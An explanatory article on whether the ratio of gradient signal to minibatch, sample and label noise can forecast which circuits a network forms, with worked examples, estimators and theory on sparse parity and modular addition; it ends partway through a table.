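# Gradient signal and noise as predictors of which circuits a neural network forms

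## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. This often takes many thousands of steps. When researchers analyse trained networks, they sometimes find circuits, which are groups of weights that carry out a recognisable computation, such as adding two numbers or copying a name from earlier in a text. Nobody designs these circuits, and no accepted theory explains why training produces one circuit rather than another that would work equally well.

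One proposal tries to explain which circuits form by looking at individual training steps. Each step changes every weight, but the changes to a forming circuit's weights keep pointing in the same direction, while changes to the rest of the network vary in direction and mostly cancel out. The consistent part of these changes is the gradient signal, and the erratic part is noise. If the proposal is right, the ratio of signal to noise, measured on the right group of weights, should predict which circuits form, in what order, how fast and how robustly.

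### Steps, minibatches and circuits

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is on an example. Its gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. A gradient step multiplies each entry by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. Ideally the step would use the full gradient, which is the average over all the training examples. Computing that average takes a lot of computation, so practitioners average over a small random selection, a minibatch, and draw a new one for the next step. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average but differs from it on any particular draw, and *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) gives the usual definition of gradient noise as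 the difference between the two.

Circuits are harder to define. In *Easing Optimization Paths*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) describe a circuit as a pathway that turns some inputs into a given output, and they concede that its boundary can be somewhat subjective. A workable definition is the set of weights and neurons (the network's units) that together carry out one identifiable computation. A subnetwork is any subset of the weights or neurons, whether or not it computes anything. The difference matters for forecasting because an experimenter can choose a subnetwork before training starts but can recognise a circuit only once it has begun to carry out its computation.

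### The standard test cases

Most of the evidence comes from small artificial tasks. In sparse parity, the input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, with k much smaller than n. The network has to learn which k bits matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the product over any wrong subset has zero correlation with the answer, even if the subset is wrong by a single bit. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible subsets.

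In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must give the remainder of a + b after division by p. Networks often place each number a at the angle 2πka/p on a circle, where the whole number k is the Fourier frequency, and use trigonometric identities to score each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is correct. Each frequency gives its own circuit, and *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a 2023 post that Dmitry Vaintrob co-wrote, reports that a small transformer builds several of them side by side. Many frequencies would work equally well, so the task is well suited to studying how training selects circuits. Wang, Yao and colleagues still described the mechanism behind this selection as unclear in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026).

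In grokking, a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers first described it in networks trained on modular arithmetic with strong weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) recounts the standard analysis of modular addition, which divides training into memorisation, formation of the Fourier circuit, and cleanup.

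In a language model, an attention head carries information from earlier words to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that uses this information to continue a repeated pattern. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" has occurred and the text reaches "Ada" again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, these circuits form mostly in about the first 5,000 of 143,000 training steps.

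### A comment under a post on parity

The proposal originated in *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, which the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2025. The post concerns a harder problem related to sparse parity, in which the secret subset can be any subset of the n bits. Vaintrob argues that no gradient-based method can learn it in a feasible number of steps. The post compares the learner to a treasure hunter with a box that displays "warmer" or "colder". The reading is true with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and is otherwise random. A gradient step similarly combines a push towards the correct subset with noise from the random choice of inputs. For nearly every secret subset, the push is exponentially smaller than the noise, because different parities are uncorrelated. Vaintrob presents this as intuition for the result, not as a full proof.

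The post also offers a second view of the failure, that parity cannot be learned in steps because no simpler function is partly right and lowers the loss. In the comments, a reader suggested defining a valid "learning story" and connecting it to the way an update splits into "signal on some circuit and noise on the rest of the network". If this could be done, each circuit could be understood as the end of a training story in which each stage adds a little complexity to the one before. The reader wanted this for interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer networks, but thought the idea important only on a very generous reading of the post.

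Vaintrob agreed with the general picture and saw a lot of evidence for it in both toy models and language models, but was less sure that the parity argument would generalize. The argument relies on parity functions being orthogonal on strings of bits, meaning any two have zero correlation, so that an update separates into one component for each candidate subset. Most algorithms a network might learn have no such family of orthogonal functions. Vaintrob thought a rigorous extension would need either a toy setting or a simplifying assumption that learnable algorithms behave as if they were independent, and pointed to existing work on "leap complexity" as a toy case where a similar idea does explain step-by-step learning.

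Odonnat and colleagues reached much the same idea in the same month by watching a network train. Their one-layer transformer had to add the first few numbers in a short sequence and ignore the rest. They plotted how much attention it paid to each of eight positions during training. Attention to the three irrelevant positions rose after some minibatches and fell after others, while attention to the five relevant ones mostly rose. They hypothesise that gradient descent typically strengthens or weakens spurious circuits at random and strengthens useful ones more consistently. Their evidence is a set of plots, and they did not measure how consistent the updates were. The reader's comment contains no measurement either. Forecasting from this idea requires a number, which a short calculation provides.

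### How a small steady push outgrows the noise

Take a single weight and write its value after t steps as θ(t). Each step changes it by

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(μ + ξ(t)),

where η is the learning rate, μ is the mean gradient and ξ(t) is the fluctuation at that step, which averages zero and has standard deviation σ. Suppose for the moment that μ and σ stay constant. After T steps the mean part has moved the weight by ηTμ, in proportion to T. The fluctuations partly cancel. If they are independent, the average of the product of any two of them is zero, so the average square of their sum is just the sum of their average squares, Tσ². The typical distance they move the weight is therefore ησ√T. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, proves the same thing in a few lines for whole vectors of weights.

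Dividing the accumulated signal by the accumulated noise gives a ratio of √T × μ/σ. This ratio reaches 1 when T = (σ/μ)², so a signal ten times weaker needs a hundred times as many steps to equal the same noise. The same law applies to the treasure hunter. A commenter on Vaintrob's post calculated that if the box has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of giving a true answer, the hunter needs to press it about 2²⁰⁰ times to work out the direction.

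In a simple example, a circuit has 100 weights, each with a mean gradient of 0.01, and the rest of the network has a million weights, each with a mean gradient of zero. The noise on every weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. In one step, the noise on a circuit weight is ten times the signal, but summed over steps, the two are equal after (0.1/0.01)² = 100 steps. For the circuit as a whole, the signal in one step has length 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 and the noise has length 0.1 × √100 = 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.1. Across the whole network, the signal still has length 0.1, because only the circuit contributes to it, but the noise has length 0.1 × √1,000,100, or about 100, so the ratio is about 0.001.

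| Steps | Signal on one circuit weight (units of η) | Noise on any weight (units of η) | Accumulated ratio, circuit | Accumulated ratio, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

After 10,000 steps the circuit stands out clearly from its noise, but almost all the movement in the network as a whole is still random, so a measurement on the whole network would miss the circuit. A measurement on a random sample of the weights would miss it too. A sample of 200,000 weights would include only about 20 from the circuit, and the per-step ratio would again be 0.001. The ratio therefore depends on which subnetwork is measured, and choosing the right one before the circuit exists is a separate problem.

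Earlier work applied the idea to the network as a whole. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) divides training into a drift phase, in which the mean gradient dominates, and a later diffusion phase, in which the training error has levelled off and noise dominates. These phases describe how far training has progressed but don't identify which circuit is forming.

Real training breaks both assumptions of the calculation. The mean changes as the weights change, so the crossover time is at best a guide to a stretch of training when the gradient changes little. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove a version that allows for this. They follow the network's predictions on test data as the weights change and show that the mean part can accumulate in proportion to the number of steps, while the fluctuations grow only with the square root of that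 number. However, their "signal" is a direction in the space of outputs and may not correspond to any circuit.

Independence also fails, but in a way that helps the signal. Practitioners usually shuffle the training set and go through all of it, a pass called an epoch, before reusing any example. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) points out that if the weights hardly move during an epoch, the fluctuations must sum to zero by its end, because the minibatches together make up the full training set. Noise from shuffled data therefore grows more slowly than the square root of T.

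### Minibatch noise, sample noise and label noise

All of this concerns minibatch noise, which comes from the choice of examples for each step. It shrinks as minibatches grow and vanishes when every step uses all the training data.

The training set is itself a sample. The ideal target is the population gradient, the average over the whole distribution the examples come from, and the gap between it and the gradient on the full training set is sample noise. At fixed weights this gap is the same at every step, so it belongs to the mean part of the update and accumulates in proportion to T, as the signal does. Only more data, not longer training, can separate the two. Litman and Guo show that on a direction with no true signal, this spurious drift shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, provided that swapping two examples for fresh ones would barely change the gradients.

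If the noise of 0.1 in the worked example comes from minibatches of 100 examples, the gradient of a single example has a standard deviation of 1. A training set of 10,000 examples then leaves sample noise of 1/√10,000 = 0.01 on every weight, which equals the signal. A million irrelevant weights would each drift as fast as the circuit does, in directions that help fit these particular examples. On the same simple assumptions, sample noise overtakes accumulated minibatch noise after one epoch, or n/b steps, where n is the number of training examples and b is the minibatch size. Grokking happens in networks that pass over a small training set many times, so sample noise obscures the signal more than minibatch noise does there. If each step uses the whole training set, a ratio that counts only minibatch noise is infinite for every subnetwork with a nonzero gradient, so it can't predict which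 circuits will form. Any reported signal-to-noise ratio should therefore specify which kind of noise it counts.

Label noise means errors in the answers attached to the training examples, and its effect depends on whether those errors change at every step or stay fixed. *Generalization Bounds for Label Noise Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) analyses a procedure that adds fresh random errors to the labels at every step. These errors add a zero-mean term to the update, which accumulates like minibatch noise. Permanent errors in the training set behave differently because the network trains on the same errors in every epoch. *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise* (2024) splits the mean gradient into a part from correct labels and a part from wrong ones, and treats both as drift.

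Random label errors also weaken the signal. If a quarter of all ±1 labels have the wrong sign, the average label is half its true value, and under a squared-error loss the part of the gradient that depends on the label also halves. In the example, the signal would fall to 0.005 and the crossover would take 400 steps instead of 100, even with no extra noise. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) describes a similar effect in image classifiers trained with large minibatches, where more wrong labels mainly shrink the true gradient without changing its direction. Wrong labels can also make minibatch noise persist late in training. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) shows that in linear regression with clean labels, the weights stop fluctuating around the solution because every example's gradient is zero at a perfect fit.

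Besides interfering with learning, label noise produces a consistent gradient of its own for a while, even though no general rule underlies it. Wang and colleagues report that in modular addition the loss on corrupted examples can fall faster at first than the loss on clean ones. With correct labels, two different sums that share the number a never have the same answer. Random labels can give them the same answer, and examples that share both a number and a label reinforce each other's gradients.

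### Four things the ratio might predict

No study appears to have measured the gradient signal-to-noise ratio separately on many subnetworks during training and then used it to forecast circuits in new runs. The closest is *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026), which feeds a gradient signal-to-noise measure, taken on a random sample of up to 200,000 weights, into models that forecast how a run will turn out, but not which circuits it will form. A proper test would require measuring the ratio before the circuit is visible, forecasting circuits in runs that weren't used to develop the method, and outperforming predictors that need less compute, such as the size of the signal alone or the initial weights.

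Identity is the question of which circuit forms when several could solve the task. For modular addition, an experimenter could rank the possible frequencies by their ratios early in a fresh run and check whether the finished network uses the top few. The initial weights are a strong rival predictor. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) describes experiments on pairs of partly trained networks, in which one network (the recipient) is given the weight direction of the other (the donor) while the overall size of its weights is held fixed. Training then resumes. As the implanted direction moved gradually from the recipient's to the donor's, the final circuit at first stayed the recipient's, then switched to the donor's within a narrow range. If the weight direction at a checkpoint already determines the final circuit, the ratio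 has to add information beyond that direction to be useful.

A successful forecast of order would give the sequence in which circuits appear within one run, including which ones appear at nearly the same time. The 2023 post on modular addition found that Fourier circuits form one after another, but often in pairs or triples, and it notes that this is unlikely if training finds circuits one at a time at random moments. The ratio account can explain the grouping only if circuits that form together had similar ratios beforehand, which could be checked. Order can also arise because one circuit needs another's output. In a 2026 discussion under *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a participant describes networks that are trained on a 16-bit parity and given the parities of smaller groups of bits as extra targets. These networks learn the 4-bit and 8-bit parities first and then combine them. To predict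 this order, the ratio would have to be low for the 16-bit circuit at the start and rise once the smaller circuits exist.

The speed at which a circuit forms provides the sharpest test, because it should depend on different things if the signal matters alone than if the signal-to-noise ratio matters. If the crossover time (σ/μ)² governs learning, halving the noise cuts the time to a quarter. But under plain SGD with a constant mean gradient, a weight drifts by an average of ημ per step, so the average time it needs to reach a given size depends on the signal and not the noise. An experimenter can increase the minibatch size, which reduces the noise without changing the population gradient, and see whether the circuit forms sooner. The result may depend on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so noise directly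 slows the drift and the ratio is more likely to matter.

Robustness covers both how reliably a circuit forms and how well it lasts. To test the first, one could start many runs from the same initial weights with different minibatches and check whether circuits with high early ratios form in a larger share of them. To test the second, one could perturb the trained weights, or train further on other data, and check whether those circuits lose less accuracy. The ratio might predict formation but not durability, since a circuit could form in every run and still break easily.

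## How signal and noise are measured in part of a network

In the worked example, the mean gradient and the noise were given. In a real network, a researcher has to estimate both from the gradients of a limited number of examples. Most estimators come from research on generalisation (why networks do well on new data) or on how large minibatches should be. They were not designed for circuits, but most work on any subnetwork if one keeps only the gradient entries for its weights.

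### One weight at a time

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, define a ratio for each weight separately. If a single example's gradient on that weight has mean μ and standard deviation ρ over the whole data distribution, the ratio is

r = μ²/ρ².

The ratio r is the squared signal-to-noise ratio for a single example. Averaging over a minibatch of B examples divides the variance by B, so the squared signal-to-noise ratio of a step is Br. A circuit weight in the worked example has μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, so r = 0.0001. With B = 100, Br is 0.01, and its square root is the per-step ratio of 0.1 found earlier.

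The ratio bears on generalisation because every step fits accidents of the training set along with the general pattern. Liu and colleagues compare how much one small step is expected to lower the loss on new data with how much it lowers the training loss. If the step uses all n training examples and changes only one weight, their formula reduces to

(fall in test loss) / (fall in training loss) = nr/(nr + 1).

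With 10,000 training examples, the circuit weight has nr = 1, meaning that sample noise equals the signal, so only half of the improvement carries over to new data. For many weights, the result is an average of the terms for each weight, in proportion to its contribution to the fall in training loss. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the formula matched the measured values early in training across many training-set sizes, network widths and amounts of label noise. The match was less close later in training, as expected, because the derivation assumes that the network has not yet begun to overfit.

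In image classifiers trained on real labels, the average ratio rose early and stayed high. With random labels it stayed low, even though the training loss went to zero. A smaller experiment, in which a network with 20 hidden neurons was trained to multiply two numbers, helps explain the rise. The average ratio on the network's second-layer weights rose only if the first layer was free to learn, and most of the hidden neurons whose second-layer weights had rising ratios became better correlated with the answer. So a high ratio on a late-layer weight can mean that useful features have already formed in earlier layers. This is a problem for forecasting, because the ratio may reflect progress that a simpler test would also detect.

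*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) describes research on this ratio as "relatively underexplored". It lists some later uses of the ratio, such as searching for better network architectures, but none of them concerns circuits.

### Coherence across examples

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) makes the same comparison between examples but treats the gradient as a whole. The coherent gradients hypothesis is that similar examples have similar gradients, which add up when the optimiser averages them, so each step is largest in the directions that help many examples. Suppose each of two examples can be fitted in two equally good ways, one private to that example and one that both share. The sum of their gradients is twice as strong in the shared direction as in either private one, so the network learns the shared solution faster.

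Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, turn this into a number. If g is the gradient of one example, coherence is

α = |average of g|² / average of |g|².

Coherence, α, equals 1 if all the gradients are identical. If the gradients of m examples are all perpendicular and equally long, it equals 1/m, so Chatterjee and Zielinski usually report mα. They interpret mα as the number of examples that each example helps, including itself. For a single weight, α = r/(1 + r), where r is the per-weight ratio, so each can be calculated from the other.

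In Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy dataset, each of four examples depends on one private input and one input that all four share. Coherence is 1 on the shared weight and 1/4, the value for four perpendicular gradients, on the private weights. Over the whole network it is 5/8, the average of the two. Averaging also hides differences between layers in large networks, and they call the whole-network average a "blunt instrument". For ResNet-50, an image classifier, mα on a sample of 50,000 examples peaked at about 40 on real photographs and usually stayed below 5 on images of pure noise. For AlexNet, an older classifier, it reached 40 even on pure noise. The difference between real and noise images showed up only when mα was measured layer by layer. On noise images, AlexNet's first layer had an mα of about 1, meaning that every example pushed it in a different direction.

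Chatterjee tested the hypothesis in 2020 with two experiments, neither of which examined circuits. The first made examples less alike by shuffling the labels of between 25% and 100% of the MNIST training images, and trained the same network on each version. Every network eventually fitted all its labels, but more label noise made training slower, and the networks fitted the correctly labelled images before the corrupted ones. The second experiment clipped the most extreme per-example gradients for each weight in a minibatch of 100, which weakens any update that comes from only a few examples. With at least two gradients clipped at each end, training accuracy never rose above the share of correct labels, so the networks largely failed to memorise the wrong ones. This is the stronger result, because the experiment changed the gradients directly and tested a prediction about which learning would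 suffer. However, heavy clipping also made accuracy fall after reaching a peak.

Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that the link between coherence and generalisation runs in one direction only, since a network can generalise with low coherence if it has plenty of examples or trains briefly. Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) later complicated the link further in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*. They trained networks from larger and larger initial weights until some fitted the training set perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. They tried several gradient measures on these networks. Agreement among examples of the same class tracked generalisation, but gradient diversity, which equals 1/(mα), did not.

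Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, found low test error in networks that predict fluid flow, even though the networks' gradients agreed only between nearby moments of similar flows. They conclude that the networks had learned local rules rather than the physical law behind all the flows. A network can therefore have low test error without broad agreement among its gradients, and which of the two better indicates the computation it has learned depends on what one means by generalisation.

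When measuring a circuit's gradient coherence, the choice of examples matters as much as the choice of weights. Suppose one example in a hundred uses the circuit, and each of these gives the circuit's weights the same nonzero gradient, while the other examples give them zero gradient. Coherence on those weights is then 0.01 over all the data but 1 over the examples that use the circuit.

### Comparing two batch sizes

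Computing a separate gradient for every example is slow in large networks. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, use a measure that needs only minibatch gradients. Their gradient noise scale, in its simple form, is

N = tr(Σ)/|G|²,

where G is the population gradient and tr(Σ) is the variance of a single example's gradient, added up over the weights. N is the minibatch size at which signal and noise are equal, and α = 1/(1 + N). McCandlish and colleagues wanted to know how large a minibatch can get before it wastes computation. The noise scale predicted this to within roughly a factor of ten, on tasks where the answer ranged from 20 examples to over 10 million.

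The obvious way to measure the signal is to take the length of a minibatch gradient, but this gives too large a value. A minibatch gradient is G plus noise. The noise averages to zero, but its square does not, so

average of |G_B|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B.

Measuring at two batch sizes, b and a larger B, gives two equations in two unknowns:

|G|² = (B|G_B|² − b|G_b|²)/(B − b)

tr(Σ) = (|G_b|² − |G_B|²)/(1/b − 1/B).

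The circuit of 100 weights in the worked example has |G|² = 0.01 and tr(Σ) = 100. With 100 examples per minibatch, the average squared length of the measured gradient is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, so the measured gradient is about ten times as long as the true gradient. With 10,000 examples, the average squared length is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Using these two averages, the first formula gives (200 − 101)/9,900 = 0.01, which is the true |G|².

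| Subnetwork | Squared length, 100 examples | Squared length, 10,000 examples | Estimated signal, squared | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit (100 weights) | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 100 irrelevant weights | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 | infinite |
| Whole network | 10,001.01 | 100.02 | 0.01 | about 100 million |

At the smaller batch size, the raw gradient lengths of the circuit and of an equal number of irrelevant weights differ by only 1%, so ranking subnetworks by raw gradient length mostly ranks them by noise.

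These figures are averages, and single measurements vary around them. If the noise is normally distributed, one pair of measurements estimates the circuit's squared signal of 0.01 with a typical error of about 0.003. For the whole network, the typical error is about 0.2, so a researcher would have to average about 400 pairs to reduce it to the size of the squared signal. The estimator is therefore far more precise on a small, well-chosen subnetwork than on the whole network.

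If both batches come from a fixed training set, the estimator separates minibatch noise from the full training gradient, but the sample noise stays in the "signal". To remove the sample noise too, one can take the dot product of the gradients from two separate sets of examples that the network has not trained on. The errors in the two gradients are independent, so the dot product averages to |G|².

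### Leading directions of recent updates

All of these estimators freeze the network and compare gradients at one point. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) instead compares the last 10 to 30 training updates. The method puts the dot product of every pair of updates into a Gram matrix, whose eigenvalues give the amount of movement along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For two updates of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so nearly all the movement lies along one direction. If the updates are perpendicular, both eigenvalues are 1. Xu sorts the directions by amount of movement and keeps those before the largest proportional drop, usually one to three.

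Xu argues that the cut between the leading directions and the rest separates strong signal from weak signal, not signal from noise. In the language models studied, even the weakest direction in a window of ten updates was at least nine times larger than the calculated threshold for detecting a signal in noise. However, Xu assumes very little noise. Under Adam's rescaling, a weight that receives only noise still moves by a sizeable fraction of the learning rate, far more than Xu's formula allows. Repeating the same stretch of training with different minibatches would be a more direct check, since a direction that carries signal should reappear. Xu also accepts that noise may matter in an analysis of single layers with about a thousand weights, which is closer to the scale of a circuit.

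Changes in this gap came before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, and in one of the 24 runs without it. The gap may therefore help predict when a network will change. It is little help in predicting which circuit will form, because a leading direction usually involves weights from all over the network.

### Coordinates and loss

The signal-to-noise ratio depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. Suppose two weights each have a mean gradient of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, and their noise is always equal and opposite. Each weight has a ratio of 0.1, but the noise cancels in their sum, leaving only signal. Their difference has a ratio of zero. A Fourier circuit could similarly be hard to see in any single weight but clear in the right combination of weights.

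Summing signal and noise over a whole subnetwork makes the result independent of rotations like this one, but not of scale. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output, but it halves the gradients on the incoming weights and doubles those on the outgoing weights. Each weight keeps the same signal-to-noise ratio, but the ratio for the whole neuron moves towards that of the outgoing weights. One option is to measure in the units that Adam uses, but McCandlish and colleagues got mixed results when they rescaled gradients this way.

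The ratio also changes as the loss falls, whether or not any circuit is forming. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale typically grows during training, because the mean gradient shrinks faster than the noise. Language models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale when their losses were equal. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, explain part of this. If a network is too small to fit every example, the gradients on individual examples stay large even at the best achievable weights, where their average is zero. SGD never quite settles there, and the ratio levels off at a value that depends on the learning rate. In a larger image classifier, the full and minibatch gradients both kept shrinking. By their fitted curve, when the full gradient fell a hundredfold, the minibatch gradients fell only 36-fold, so the ratio dropped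 by nearly a factor of three.

Chatterjee and Zielinski found that coherence can be very high in the first few steps, even on random data, because the gradients of all the examples push towards correcting a badly scaled starting point. After that, coherence usually rises to a peak and falls on both real and random data, so a peak alone is not evidence of a circuit. Two networks are best compared at equal loss, and two subnetworks at the same step of the same run.

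### Measuring a circuit before it exists

The biggest difficulty is that researchers usually identify a circuit only after training. They can then compute the signal-to-noise ratio on the circuit's weights in saved copies of the network, but choosing the weights in hindsight can produce a high ratio throughout training even when there was no signal.

Suppose someone trains the example network for 100 steps, picks the 100 irrelevant weights that moved furthest and calls them a circuit. Noise alone moves a typical weight by about 1 unit of η in that time. If the noise is normally distributed, the top 100 out of a million will have moved by about 4.1 units on average. Dividing by 100 steps gives an apparent mean gradient of 0.041, about four times the true signal on the real circuit. Recomputing the gradients with fresh minibatches removes this error, because the noise that moved those weights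 does not recur. Studying only circuits that formed still biases the results, because other candidates may have had equally high ratios without forming circuits, and nobody would have measured them.

One remedy is to fix the subnetworks, or masks, before training. An experimenter can measure every layer, every attention head or every neuron's incoming weights. But these masks can include many weights outside the circuit, which dilute its signal. If the 100 circuit weights sit inside a block of 10,000, the per-step ratio for the block is 0.01 instead of 0.1. A mask taken from a finished run fits the circuit more closely, but it transfers only to runs that start from the same initial weights, because different initial weights can put the same computation in different neurons.

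On some tasks, researchers can derive the candidate circuits mathematically before training. In sparse parity, they know which input bits matter, and so which input weights should receive a signal. In modular addition, they can take the gradient for the weights that represent each number and project it onto cosine and sine waves of every frequency. With p = 113, this gives 56 candidates of equal size, which can all be tracked from the first step, including those the trained network does not end up using. Using frequencies as candidates also removes the need to match neurons between runs. Such a list is seldom available for language models, which is a large part of why the evidence from them is harder to interpret.

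The result for any mask needs a baseline, such as random subnetworks with the same number of weights, drawn from the same layers. Chatterjee used a similar control to check whether correctly labelled and corrupted images contributed differently to learning, shuffling the two designations among the images and redrawing the curves. With 75% of the labels corrupted, the larger group still contributed more after shuffling, so its size alone could produce that gap. Differences in the number of weights can mislead in the same way when comparing subnetworks. Random subnetworks do not correct for hindsight, however, since the 100 weights that moved furthest in training would easily score higher. If the circuit was chosen by looking at the trained network, the controls must be selected the same way, for example in a run with shuffled answers.

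The most convincing test is to forecast which circuits will form in runs with new seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the examples. The experimenter chooses the masks, the kind of noise, the step at which to measure and the forecasting rule using one set of runs, then applies them unchanged to others. If a network ends up using 5 of 56 frequencies, a random choice of 5 will get about 0.45 of them right on average, so a method that gets two or three right in run after run is predicting better than chance. It still has to outperform predictors that are easier to compute, namely signal size and the initial weights. To check the influence of the initial weights, one can keep them fixed and vary the order of the examples. If the network ends up using the same frequencies every time, the particular minibatches had little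 effect on which circuit formed.

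## Theory of how signal strength sets learning time and order

For most networks, researchers have to estimate gradient signal and noise from samples. For a few simple tasks, they can calculate both before training starts and use them to predict how long each feature will take to learn and which will come first. Sparse parity is a good starting point because the network has only one feature to find.

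### Why a random parity gives almost no signal

Parity is hard to learn because any two different parities are uncorrelated. Multiplying them cancels the bits they share and leaves at least one other bit, so the product averages zero over random inputs. For example, x₁x₂ times x₁x₃ is x₂x₃, because x₁² = 1.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used this to bound the signal. Imagine fixing a network's weights and computing the population gradient once for every possible target function. If all these gradients are nearly the same, the gradient carries almost no information about which target is correct. The bound concerns the average squared distance between the gradient for one target and the mean over all targets. For M mutually uncorrelated targets, this is at most

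G²/M,

where G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output on one example.

The proof is short for a squared-error loss, where the population gradient is the average of (output − answer) × (output gradient). Only the part containing the answer depends on the target, and for each weight this part is the correlation between the target and that weight's output gradient. A function cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets at once, because the squares of its correlations with them add up to at most its own average square, just as a vector's squared coordinates along perpendicular axes add up to at most its squared length. Summed over all weights and all M targets, the squared correlations therefore total at most G², which is an average of at most G²/M per target.

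If the target can be the parity of any subset of 30 bits, M is 2³⁰, or about a billion, so the typical signal has length at most G/33,000. The part of a single example's gradient that depends on the answer has a typical length of G, so nearly all of it is noise. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would require averaging over about a billion examples. In the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a network with enough neurons to represent any parity did no better than chance at around 30 bits. The bound is an average over targets, so a network built around one known subset can still learn that subset easily.

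A tiny signal makes learning impossible only if error in the gradients hides it. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that the bound does not prove that SGD fails on parity, because the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Each example's gradient depends on that example's label, so the fluctuations that ordinary training averages away still contain information about the target. The formal impossibility result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe also assumes that the learner receives every gradient with a small arbitrary error.

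Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also measured a true signal-to-noise ratio on one part of a network. Each input was a set of k small images of a line sloping up or down, and the answer was the parity of the k slopes. A first network scored each image, and a second network combined the scores. When trained only on the final answer, the two networks learned the task for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely at k = 3, even after 20,000 steps. When the researchers also supplied the slope of each image, 2,500 steps were enough. They then estimated the ratio on the last layer of the first network at its initial weights, and it was extremely small from k = 3 onwards. So a measurement made on a chosen subnetwork before training matched whether training later succeeded. But the signal also shrinks as k grows, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the ratio predicts failure better than the signal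 alone.

### How the relevant bits stand out

Sparse parities are easier because there are fewer candidates. If the answer is known to depend on exactly k of n bits, M is the number of k-bit subsets, which grows roughly as n^k instead of 2^n. With n = 50 and k = 3, the bound allows a typical signal of G/140. Barak and colleagues cite a matching limit on learning speed for any method that learns only from averages over the data, each known to within an error τ. If such a method needs T averages, T/τ² must be at least a constant times n^k. More precise averages reduce T, but each takes about 1/τ² examples, so the total number of examples stays near n^k. The number of steps their networks needed in experiments grew as n to a power proportional to k, which is not far from this limit.

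An upper bound on the signal doesn't explain how training finds the right bits. Barak and colleagues show this for a single ReLU neuron with n incoming weights, all equal to 1, where n is odd. The neuron outputs the sum of the bits if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is −y × output, where y is the correct answer, so training favours large outputs on examples where y = +1. On one example, the gradient on weight i is

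−y·xᵢ if the bits sum to more than zero, and 0 otherwise.

The answer y is the product of the k relevant bits. Multiplying y by xᵢ cancels bit i if it is relevant, leaving a product of k − 1 bits, and otherwise gives a product of k + 1 bits. For k of 2 or more, the mean gradient is therefore minus half the correlation between this product and the majority vote of all n bits. The vote is +1 if most bits are +1 and −1 otherwise. These correlations are Fourier coefficients of the vote, of order k − 1 for relevant bits and k + 1 for irrelevant ones. Lower-order coefficients are larger, which produces the Fourier gap.

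Suppose n = 101 and the answer is x₁x₂. For weight 1, y·x₁ = x₂, so the signal depends on how well bit 2 alone predicts the vote. Bit 2 decides the vote only when the other 100 bits split 50 to 50, which happens with probability 0.0796. This is also the correlation between bit 2 and the vote, and the mean gradient is half of it, or about 0.04 in size. For the weight on an irrelevant bit xᵢ, the product y·xᵢ contains three bits, and the mean gradient is 0.0004 in size. The gradient on one example is zero half of the time and otherwise +1 or −1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

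| n = 101 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
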